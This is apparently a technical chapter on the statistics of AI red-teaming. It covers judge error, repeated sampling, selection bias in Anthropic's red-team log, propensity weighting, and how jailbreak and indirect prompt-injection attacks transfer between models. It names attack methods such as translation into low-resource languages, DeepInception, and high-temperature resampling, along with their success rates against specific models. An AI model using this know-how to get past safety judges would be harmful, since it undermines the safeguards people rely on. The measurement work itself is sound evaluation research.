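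Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 replies under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to cause a failure. They also raised the failure rate of other prompts from almost zero to a small rate, which is enough to produce a failure in 49 attempts.

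They also sent unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, which succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks, the best had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but any attack that uses 50 attempts should have to outperform sending the unchanged request 50 times.

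The choice of requests can also make a rate invalid. That earlier comparison used 160 requests meant to violate providers' policies. One was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can explain without harm. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violates OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline and two are harmless.

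The number of attempts varies just as much across the studies in the earlier sections, from one reply per prompt in HELM's tables to 727 attempts per request in Beyer and colleagues' full suite.

### The same attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. A trained classifier assigns a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows StrongREJECT's instructions and checks whether the reply is specific and convincing.

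Translating requests into languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language-model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. The researchers read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without any refusal phrase or help.

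Changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking, this time of two attacks on Vicuna 7B. With one reply per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting attack with up to 25 replies succeeded on 64%. When both had at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The five-reply limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies alone may not explain the reversal.

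Finally, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 100 times each. With one reply per request, none of the three judges had found a failure. With 100, keyword matching flagged at least one failure for every request, the classifier for 80% and the language-model judge for 50%. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but the measured share of requests with at least one failure ranged from half to all, depending on the judge.

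Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or check the language-model judge against independent human labels. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large for this uncertainty to matter.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. In an example from the same paper, a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time. After 50 attempts per request, it reports at least one success for 39.5% of requests, even if every reply was safe.

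### Correcting for the judge

For single replies, we can calculate the effect of judge error exactly. If α is the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{recorded rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. A model with a true failure rate of 2% then has a recorded rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, and a model with a true rate of 10% has a recorded rate of 13.5%. The second model fails five times as often as the first, but its recorded rate is only about twice as high. Nearly three quarters of the first model's recorded failures are false alarms.

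We can reverse the calculation if we know t and f:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{recorded rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For robust models, the estimated true rate depends heavily on f. A recorded rate of 6.7% implies a true rate of 3.1% if f is 4%, 2% if f is 5%, and 0.8% if f is 6%. To estimate f with a standard error of one percentage point, people would have to check about 475 safe replies.

They would also have to do this separately for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the recorded failure rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the first system's failures and flagged 16% of its safe replies, but caught 90% of the second system's failures and flagged 30% of its safe replies. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a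 particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### How a fit explains the differences

A latent-factor model has parameters only for models and prompts, so it attributes differences in counting or judging to the models and prompts themselves. In the example with true rates of 2% and 10%, the models are 1.69 apart in log-odds, but their recorded rates are only 0.78 apart. A Rasch fit would therefore underestimate the difference in robustness by more than half.

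Different counting rules can make equally robust models look different. Suppose two models each fail 2% of the time, but the first model's team logged a single reply per prompt, while the second's logged whether any of ten replies failed. The second model's recorded failure rate is then 18%, and its fitted robustness is 2.4 units lower than the first's.

If the rule varies by prompt, the error goes into the difficulties. In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, switching from the language-model judge to keyword matching moved the translated requests by almost seven units of log-odds. If a judge is misled only by certain models' replies to certain prompts, neither θ nor b can explain the pattern, but an extra latent factor can. Someone inspecting the factors might then mistake the judge's error for a special weakness of those models.

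Testing on scattered held-out cells won't reveal any of this. The held-out verdicts come from the same judges and counting rules as the visible ones, so learning a judge's habits raises a fit's AUC. To detect the problem, we can hold out all the records from one judge or team, or have a second judge score the same replies.

If we know the judge's error rates, we can include them in the fit:

$$P(\text{recorded failure}) = f + (t-f)\,\sigma\big(a(b-\theta)\big)$$

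The lowest possible recorded rate is then f, so the fit doesn't have to count false alarms on a robust model as real failures. Likewise, if a record shows only whether any of K independent attempts failed, the fit can use 1 − (1 − p)^K as the probability of at least one failure.

Both corrections require information that many logs leave out. The table lists the records needed for such a fit, adapted from those that Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping.

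| What to record | What an unrecorded difference can look like |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, system instructions and sampling settings | A change in the model's robustness |
| Exact prompt text, language and earlier conversation | A change in the prompt's difficulty |
| Every attempt in order, with the stopping rule | A less robust model or a more dangerous prompt |
| Judge version, instructions and threshold for failure | Either of these, or an extra latent factor |
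| The full reply | Any of these, if nobody can score it again |

Even careful researchers lose some of this information. Broadwater and Broadwater used models hosted by another company and did not record the model revisions or the numerical precision they ran at. Their software also added an instruction to the system message for Qwen but not for Gemma. They found and reported the added instruction, but in a log pooled from several teams its effect would have looked like a difference between the models.

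A log should at least include the models' replies, so that a team can rescore all of them with one judge. If the log has only the verdicts, the team would have to send every prompt again, possibly to models that are no longer available.

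## Anthropic's human red-team log: why the gaps are not random

Predictions for the empty cells can be badly wrong even if every recorded verdict is correct, because testers don't choose at random which cells to fill. A good example is Anthropic's log of 38,961 attacks on its own models, released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). The paper describes in detail who the testers were, what they knew and how Anthropic paid them.

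### How the testers filled the log

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. Before each attack, the tester wrote a short description of the plan. After each message, the assistant showed two replies, and the tester marked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Testers reported success about 35% of the time, and the log includes their unsuccessful attacks.

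Showing two replies gives the tester two chances per turn to get a failure. The released log has one transcript per conversation and omits the replies testers didn't choose, so we can't calculate the failure rate of a single reply from it.

The red-teamers attacked twelve models, which came in three sizes and four versions. Before each chat, the plain version received one example conversation, and the prompted version received 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection-sampling version generated 16 replies and showed the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the last version with reinforcement learning to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly. The table gives the number of attacks on each model.

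| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 46% of the attacks because Anthropic needed its replies to train the scoring model. This imbalance is fairly harmless because the reason for it didn't depend on how any particular prompt would turn out.

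The imbalance between testers matters more. About 50 testers made roughly 80% of the attacks, over 600 each on average, so the log mostly reflects what they thought to try. Some of them reused one sentence template with different words in the blanks. Ganguli and colleagues point out that most testers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed.

### Twelve models with almost no shared prompts

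Each conversation took place with a single model. If every opening message gets its own column, each column has one filled cell out of twelve, except for a few messages that testers reused. The graph of trials splits into twelve stars, one per model, like the live log of twenty models described earlier.

The design of the study partly makes up for this. Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so the prompts sent to each model should be about equally severe on average. A disconnected table needs an extra assumption of this kind, and random assignment justifies it here. The assumption is only approximate, because testers adapt to the replies they get and some may have attacked certain models more than others. The researchers checked for such differences with a regression that accounted for each tester's average effectiveness, the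 harmfulness of the stated plan and the crowdwork platform. The main results held. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size.

Comparable averages don't help predict a single cell, though. If a prompt succeeded against the largest prompted model, the log doesn't show how the other eleven would have answered it. HELM later filled many such gaps by sending 1,000 of the prompts to newer models. Whole conversations are harder to replay because a tester's later messages respond to what the original model wrote.

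### Why testers leave a cell empty

Testers choose prompts that they expect to work. In Anthropic's log, testers were told to make the assistant misbehave, so they were unlikely to write prompts that seemed hopeless. When a prompt works, testers tend to repeat it with small changes, which fills the log with variants of prompts that already worked. Testers may also stop as soon as they succeed.

Testers who can choose the model may return to the one that failed most easily. Random, blind assignment prevented this in Anthropic's log, but many public red-teaming sites and informal tests don't use it.

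Anthropic also removed conversations after the test if they matched a filter for personal information, such as addresses and identity numbers. The full log had a cluster of 916 attacks meant to draw out this kind of information. A conversation in which the model printed an address was more likely to match the filter than one in which it refused, so the released log probably understates how often these attacks succeeded. The log also lacks some successful types of attack that Anthropic's staff found in informal tests. In both cases the missing records are mostly successes, the opposite of what we would expect if testers had recorded only what worked.

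### Three types of missing data

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what causes them, using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies the scheme to tables of ratings, and it carries over directly to tables of verdicts.

- Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if the choice of cells has nothing to do with any verdict. A program that picks cells by lottery produces gaps of this type.
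- They are *missing at random* if the choice may depend on recorded verdicts but, once we know those, not on the unrecorded ones. An adaptive test does this, since it picks each prompt using only the replies so far.
- They are *missing not at random* if the choice still depends on the unrecorded verdicts after we take the recorded ones into account.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because an adaptive test needn't involve chance. The term depends only on the information used to choose the test. Suppose a tester returns to model C because it failed three logged prompts. The gaps can still be missing at random, because the choice depends on recorded verdicts. If the tester returns to C because of an unlogged chat last week, the gaps are missing not at random, even though the tester did the same thing.

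### What a fit can ignore

A maximum-likelihood fit looks for the robustness values θ and difficulties b that make the log most probable. The probability of a log includes both the verdicts and the choice of cells. Since we don't know the unseen verdicts, we add up over all the possibilities:

$$P(\text{log}) = \sum_{\text{unseen verdicts}} P(\text{choice of cells} \mid \text{all verdicts})\; P(\text{all verdicts} \mid \theta, b)$$

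If the choice depends only on recorded verdicts, the first factor is the same in every term, and we can move it outside the sum:

$$P(\text{log}) = P(\text{choice of cells} \mid \text{recorded verdicts})\; P(\text{recorded verdicts} \mid \theta, b)$$

As long as the rule for choosing cells doesn't involve θ or b, the first factor is now a constant. Dropping it doesn't change which values of θ and b maximise the expression, so we can ignore how the testers chose cells when fitting the model.

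Suppose an adaptive test sends prompt 1, then prompt 2 if the reply was unsafe or prompt 3 if it was safe. If prompts 1 and 2 have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the probability of an unsafe reply to prompt 1 followed by a safe reply to prompt 2 is p₁ × 1 × (1 − p₂). The middle factor is the probability of choosing prompt 2 after that failure, and because it equals 1, omitting it doesn't change the result.

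Suppose a tester tries prompt 2 privately and logs the result only if the reply is unsafe. An unsafe reply correctly adds a factor of p₂ to the fit. A safe reply should add a factor of 1 − p₂, but it adds nothing because the fit treats the unlogged cell as untried. After 1,000 private trials at a failure rate of 10%, the log would contain about 100 unsafe replies and no safe ones.

Testers' hunches have a similar effect, even when no one discards a record. If testers can often sense which prompts will fail, the cells they fill have higher failure rates than the cells they skip, and nothing in the log explains the difference. Anthropic requires testers to describe their plan first, which helps because it records part of the hunch. It would help more if testers also recorded what they expected from prompts they decided not to send.

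When testers stop at the first success, the failure rate calculated from a log depends heavily on which attempts the log keeps. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts draws an unsafe reply 20% of the time, and a tester tries each prompt up to four times but stops after an unsafe reply. On average, this takes 2,952 attempts and produces 590 unsafe replies.

| What the analyst uses | Apparent failure rate |
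|---|---|
| All attempts pooled | 20% |
| Average of each prompt's own share of unsafe replies | 35% |
| Last attempt on each prompt | 59% |
| Unsafe replies only | 100% |

Only the top row gives the true rate. The tester behaved the same way in every row, so the stopping rule isn't a problem if the log contains every attempt and the analyst uses a suitable calculation.

The likelihood argument applies to a fitted statistical model, not to raw failure shares. An adaptive test based on the Rasch model keeps choosing prompts that the AI model should fail about half the time, so the raw share ends up near 50% for robust and weak AI models alike. The argument also requires the fitted model to be correctly specified, meaning that its formula can reproduce the true failure rates. A single θ can't do this for a table with two factors, so the best fit depends on which cells the testers filled.

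### Songs that listeners chose to rate

Nobody seems to have measured how much it distorts predictions when red-teamers choose prompts by hunch, but researchers have measured a similar effect in recommender systems, where people choose what to rate. In 2006, Marlin and colleagues asked listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They compared these ratings with the one-to-five-star ratings that the same listeners had entered on their own.

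In a survey, 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, but only 37% said this of songs they felt neutral about. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the chosen ones. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song in both groups, and the two ratings mostly agreed. The difference therefore came almost entirely from which songs people chose to rate.

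The researchers used random ratings from 400 of the listeners to estimate the chance that a rating would enter the ordinary log. It was 22.5% for a song the listener would give five stars and 1.4% for one they would give one star, a ratio of 16 to 1.

They then fitted a model that sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes. They trained it on about 218,000 ratings that 10,000 listeners had chosen to enter and tested it on 50,000 random ratings. The lowest average error was 1.21 stars when they ignored the selection. Building in the selection rates from the 400 listeners reduced it to 0.71 stars.

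Adding taste groups also made the model that ignored selection slightly worse on the random songs, even though it matched the chosen songs better and better. Someone with only the ordinary log would have mistaken the extra groups for an improvement.

The gain mostly depended on having the random ratings to set the selection rates. When the researchers estimated those rates from the ordinary log and used the 400-listener estimates only as a prior, the fit beat the one that ignored selection but was still far from 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars. A red-team log without a random sample is worse still, because it provides no estimates to use as a prior.

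### Weighting by propensity

If we know the probability that testers would fill each cell, called its propensity, we can correct for the selection by giving more weight to the kinds of cells that they seldom fill. Let π be a cell's propensity, y its verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and N the number of cells in the table. The inverse-propensity estimate of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{tested cells}} \frac{y_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}$$

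A cell with a propensity of 0.1 appears in the log one time in ten and is weighted by ten when it does, so on average it counts once. The same holds for every cell with a nonzero propensity, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a pool holds two groups of 1,000 prompts each for one model. The model fails on 60% of the prompts in the first group and 5% in the second. Testers try each prompt in the first group with probability 0.9 and each in the second with probability 0.1.

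| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures in the log | 540 | 5 | 545 |
| Failures after weighting | 540 / 0.9 = 600 | 5 / 0.1 = 50 | 650 |

The log has a failure rate of 545 in 1,000, or 54.5%. Weighting gives 650 in 2,000, or 32.5%, which is the true rate.

The weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Each failure in the second group adds half a percentage point, nine times as much as a failure in the first. If testers tried only 1% of the second group, they would see ten of its prompts, and each failure would count a hundred times. The estimate would be 30% with no failures among those ten, 35% with one and 40% with two. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N often reduces this noise but introduces a small bias.

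If testers never try the second group, no weighting can correct the estimate. The formula gives 30% because it counts all the untested prompts as safe. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 60%, which would be right only if the untested prompts failed as often as the tested ones. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how often the model would fail on the untested group.

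Weighting by group also corrects only for selection between the groups. Suppose the model would fail on 50 of the 1,000 prompts in the second group, and testers, following hunches, tried 25 of those 50 and 75 of the 950 it would answer safely. The log then has 25 failures among 100 prompts, and weighting by ten gives 250 failures instead of 50. The overall estimate becomes 42.5%. To correct this, we would need separate propensities for prompts that fail (25/50, or 0.5) and prompts that don't (75/950, or about 0.08).

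### What weighting achieved, and what it needed

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of weighting to matrix factorisation in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They weight each tested cell's error by 1/π, both when fitting the model and when estimating how accurate a set of predictions is.

The second use matters for held-out tests. The researchers filled in a whole table of film ratings, so they knew every true value, then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for the same number of mistaken five-star ratings. The true ratings of those films were one star in the first set and four stars in the second. The results table gives the average error in stars.

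| Mistaken five-star predictions | True error | Estimate from revealed cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| For four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the worse set looked about 16 times better than the other, because its mistakes were on films whose ratings seldom appeared. We run the same risk if we test predictions on a hidden fifth of a red-team log, because a predictor that greatly overestimates the danger of mild prompts makes most of its mistakes in cells that testers skip.

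Schnabel and colleagues also tested weighted fitting on real ratings. They used Yahoo song ratings from the LaunchCast study and a new dataset in which 290 online workers shopped for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The comparison included *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014), which fits the ratings and the pattern of missing ratings together. The table gives the mean squared error on the random ratings.

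| Method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Factorisation with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Joint model of ratings and gaps | 2.175 | 1.214 |
| The same model, ignoring the gaps | 2.166 | 1.220 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% for songs and 9% for coats. For songs, the researchers used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. For coats, they had no such sample and predicted which coats people would rate from facts such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour. The datasets differ in other ways, so the random sample may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern agrees with the LaunchCast results. The joint model gained almost nothing from modelling the gaps, although in its developers' own tests it had beaten the version that ignores them.

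The song propensities came from Bayes' rule. With failures in place of star ratings, it reads

$$P(\text{tested} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{tested})\; P(\text{tested})}{P(\text{fails})}$$

In the example with hunches, the second group gives 0.25 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 0.5, the propensity we needed. Both numbers in the numerator come from the log, but the 5% in the denominator is the failure rate of the whole group, which has to come from a random sample. That sample already gives the average failure rate without any weighting. The propensities let us use the much larger log to fit individual cells.

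The propensities don't have to be exact. If we set the second group's propensity to 0.2 in the first example, instead of the true 0.1, the estimate is 31.3%, which is far closer to 32.5% than the raw 54.5% is. Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor estimates of the propensities gave better results than ignoring the selection. But in that experiment the selection depended only on the rating, as their method assumed, and the estimates were poor because the random sample was small. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people select for a reason that the method leaves out.

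### Propensities for prompts nobody wrote

Unlike a radio service, which has a fixed catalogue of songs, red-teamers make up prompts as they go. Their log therefore has no list of the prompts they could have sent but didn't, and without one a propensity has no clear meaning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, notes that open-ended red-teaming can uncover unexpected failures, but that nobody knows the prompts' difficulty or how well they cover the possible attacks until afterwards. The chapter recommends a written test specification, with a minimum number of prompts per category, and a reusable bank of prompts with known difficulties. Such a bank would also list the prompts that red-teamers could have sent.

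Even with a list, some propensities would be zero or close to it. Anthropic encouraged its testers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, so they could avoid whole topics. Ganguli and colleagues also found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The propensities of the remaining prompts depend heavily on the habits of about 50 people, which probably changed as they learned what worked.

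*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) estimates unknown propensities from the pattern of gaps. The method makes a second table with a 1 for each filled cell and a 0 for each empty one. This table has no gaps, so a matrix-completion method can smooth it into estimates of the propensities. That works if a few factors explain who rates what, as when some viewers rate action films and others rate documentaries.

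The method replaces the assumption that cells are missing at random with three others: the table of propensities has a simple structure, people fill each cell independently of the others, and no propensity is zero. Ma and Chen acknowledge that real data can violate the last two. On the random coat ratings, their weights cut the squared error of one completion method from 1.064 to 0.998, left another almost unchanged (1.000 and 0.999), and raised a third from 1.168 to 1.471.

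The method would suit red-team logs poorly. In Anthropic's log, nearly every column has one filled cell, so the pattern of gaps shows how many attacks each model received but almost nothing about why testers wrote these prompts and not others. Ma and Chen's bound on the error of the weighted estimate also shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rows and of columns, so going from 12 models to 192 would only halve the part that depends on the number of models.

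Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities*, let the probability of seeing an entry depend on its value through an unknown function, which they estimate along with the table. They prove that their estimates approach the truth as a low-rank table grows. Their method allows for testers who favour prompts that will fail. But the same function must apply to the whole table, so two cells with equal failure rates must be equally likely to have a trial. That can't be true of Anthropic's log, because one model received about 15 times as many attacks as some others.

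It is hard to tell from a log which of these assumptions is right. If half of the recorded trials are failures, the pool might have a failure rate of 50%, with testers choosing prompts at random. Or it might have a failure rate of 5%, with testers 19 times as likely to pick any given failing prompt as any given passing one. We can only distinguish these cases with trials that the testers didn't choose.

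### A small random sample

The practical remedy is to reserve part of the budget for cells chosen by a random number generator. The team first fixes a list of models and prompts, then draws the cells and runs every one, including those that look pointless, because skipping those would make the sample non-random. The team leaves these verdicts out of the fit and uses them to check its predictions.

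Suppose the table has 20 models and 1,000 prompts, and the overall failure rate is about 5%. A random sample of 400 cells (2% of the table) would estimate the average failure rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to show that a fit predicting 30% is wrong. But the sample would contain only about 20 failures, so a measured AUC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The team could tell a useful predictor from guessing but might not be able to choose between two good ones.

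The main drawback of a random sample is that about 380 trials end in a safe reply and find nothing new. Those trials may not cost much, though. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.50 per attack, largely because people had to write the prompts and hold the conversations. With a random sample of existing prompts, nobody has to write new ones, and a program can send them.

The team can get more failures from the same number of trials by drawing some cells more often, as long as it knows each cell's probability of being drawn (its propensity). Suppose the fit marks 1,000 of the 20,000 cells as high-risk, and 40% of these fail, compared with 3% of the rest. Drawing 200 cells from each part would produce about 86 failures, whereas a plain sample of 400 would produce about 19. The propensities are 0.2 for high-risk cells and about 0.01 for the rest, and weighting by them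 gives an average almost as precise as the plain sample's (a standard error of 1.2 points). The extra failures make it much easier to check the high predictions. The low-risk part would still yield only about six failures, so the team would learn less about dangerous cells that the fit had missed.

The random trials and the log also need the same judge. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of Anthropic's conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original testers was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with the ratings reduced to success or failure. If testers judged the log and a program judged the random trials, part of the difference in results would come from the judges.

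A team that also wants to estimate propensities, or to connect models that share no prompts, needs random trials for fitting as well as testing. It can split the sample, as Marlin and colleagues did, using 400 listeners to estimate the selection rates and 5,000 others to test the predictions. CollabEval's correction also requires random trials, but only in the new model's row.

A sample of any size represents only the list the team drew it from, and that list may consist of prompts that testers kept because some model had failed on them.

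## Prompts selected against one model: distorted rankings and inflated rates

Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts to a model once each. The model fails 100 of the prompts half the time and the other 900 only 2% of the time, so the testers see about 68 failures, 50 from the first group and 18 from the second. If they save those 68 prompts and discard the rest, the failure rate in their log is 100%. When they send the 68 prompts to the model again, it fails about 25 of them, or 37%, compared with 6.8% on the full set.

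The fall from 100% to 37% is an example of regression to the mean. Some prompts entered the log because they are dangerous, and others because the model happened to give an unsafe reply to a mild prompt, which it would rarely do again. Among the 932 discarded prompts, failures rise from none on the first try to about 43 on the second. Replaying the full set would therefore give about 68 failures again, but only 25 of them on prompts that failed the first time.

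Fitted difficulties are wrong for the same reason. If we fit a Rasch model to the 68 recorded failures, with θ = 0 for the model and a standard normal prior on difficulty, each prompt gets a difficulty b of 0.40 and a predicted failure rate of 60%. The prior can't correct this, because the log omits the 932 prompts that didn't fail, which would show how mild a typical prompt is. Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't help either, because safe replies had no chance of entering the log. With all 1,000 verdicts, and enough repeated trials to show how much failure rates vary, a fit could predict a failure rate of 37% for a prompt that failed once and 4.6% for one that didn't.

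Testers who can't keep everything can at least replay each successful prompt and estimate the failure rate from the replay alone. They could also keep only the prompts on which the model fails both times. In the example, this leaves about 25 prompts, nearly all of them dangerous, and the model fails on 49% of them in a third trial. But this filter discards half of the dangerous prompts the testers had found. And because the second trial is now part of the selection, only the third gives a fair estimate of the failure rate.

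### Two equally robust models

Replaying the prompts removes the effect of luck, but the kept prompts still over-represent the first model's weaknesses. Call that model A, and suppose model B also fails 100 of the 1,000 prompts half the time and the rest 2% of the time, but shares only 60 of those 100 with A. The testers keep the 68 prompts that A failed and replay them on both models. A fails 37% of them and B fails 24%. The models are equally robust on the full set, but B looks safer because the testers selected prompts by A's failures, and A would look safer if they had selected by B's.

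### Eighteen adversary models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of distortion using 18 language-understanding models and four public test sets. The models are far smaller than today's chat models. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

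Each model took a turn as the adversary, the model used to decide which items stayed in the test. The researchers trained the adversary on a small part of the training data and extracted its internal representation of every item. They trained many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a random subset of the training items, and removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few easy items were left. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items. Separately, they trained all 18 models on the full training data and scored each one on every filtered test.

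Filtering with stronger adversaries generally lowered scores on all four tests. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but no model scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, but some of that change is probably noise. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored about 35–45% against strong adversaries, so close together that a few items can change the order. If a filtered test had 1,000 items, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 1.5 points, while 18 models spread over ten points are only 0.6 points apart on average.

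When the researchers used one model as the adversary to filter a test and then scored another built on the same pretrained base, the second model's rank usually fell by several places and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. The two models were trained on the task separately, so the remaining items must have been hard because of something in the base model they shared.

Filtering also favoured disputed items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and at least three had to agree. Stronger adversaries left items with lower agreement, while agreement on the items removed in the first round was always high. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that a mixture of adversaries might be fairer to each model, but it would still select disputed items, because every adversary did.

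The researchers ran smaller tests on two datasets that people had written to fool a model, which is closer to red-teaming. For ANLI, writers worked against BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. About half of the models scored at chance on the first round, and nearly all did on the later rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the rounds written against it. A model that merely lacked the ability would have scored at chance, so the lower score is a clear sign of selection. AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions written against three separate models, gave broadly similar results. Only two of the adversaries in these datasets were among the 18 models, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about how much this kind of writing disadvantages the model it targets.

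### What carries over to red-team prompts

Red-teamers who keep the prompts that one model failed on will collect that model's particular weaknesses, as ANLI's writers did. They will also collect the judge's mistakes, which correspond to disputed labels.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to safety tests. These tests have no chance level for scores to fall towards, so the largest changes in ranking on MNLI have no direct counterpart. Chat models also sample their replies, so regression to the mean adds to the effect of any model-specific weakness. Developers may train their models against similar harmful requests, which could lead them to share more or fewer weaknesses than the 18 models did. Finding out requires sending prompts that worked on one model to others.

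### Attacks that worked on a second model

This evidence comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. In both, participants tried to get AI agents, which can use tools such as email, to take forbidden actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which the UK AI Security Institute sponsored. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The researchers chose 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each model and task, and ran them on other models.

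Attacks worked most often on the model they were found on. Those found on robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, and attacks transferred easily between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Zou and colleagues inspected entries and found some that had passed the automatic judges without meeting the criteria, so the selected attacks included some judge errors.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. This time, participants could only plant text in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers sampled 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks and ran each one once on each of 15 models, except that they ran attacks needing image input only on models that accept images.

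In the competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the selected attacks, they ranged from 2.5% for Opus to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, did better on the selected attacks (45%) than Qwen and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The table gives the share of attacks that worked, by the model they came from.

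| Source of the attacks | Attacks | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The right baseline for these figures is the replay success rate on the source model, not 100%, because every attack had worked once on its source but many failed there when replayed. Replays on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time, about the same as on several weaker models. An attack that works on a second model 50% of the time may therefore be as effective there as on its source.

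Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, but a single scale of robustness would produce the same asymmetry. For example, with 900 prompts at b = 0 and 100 at b = 4, the Rasch model predicts that a weak model with θ = 0 fails about 548 prompts, and that a robust model with θ = 4 also fails 10% of those. The robust model fails about 66 prompts in total, and the weak model also fails 86% of those. The easy transfer between related models is better evidence for additional latent factors, because one θ per model can't account for it.

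The row for Opus is also uncertain. With 44 attacks, a rate of 44% has a standard error of 7 points. Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so its attacks come from a few scenarios that may be easier to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which the researchers warn may inflate transfer.

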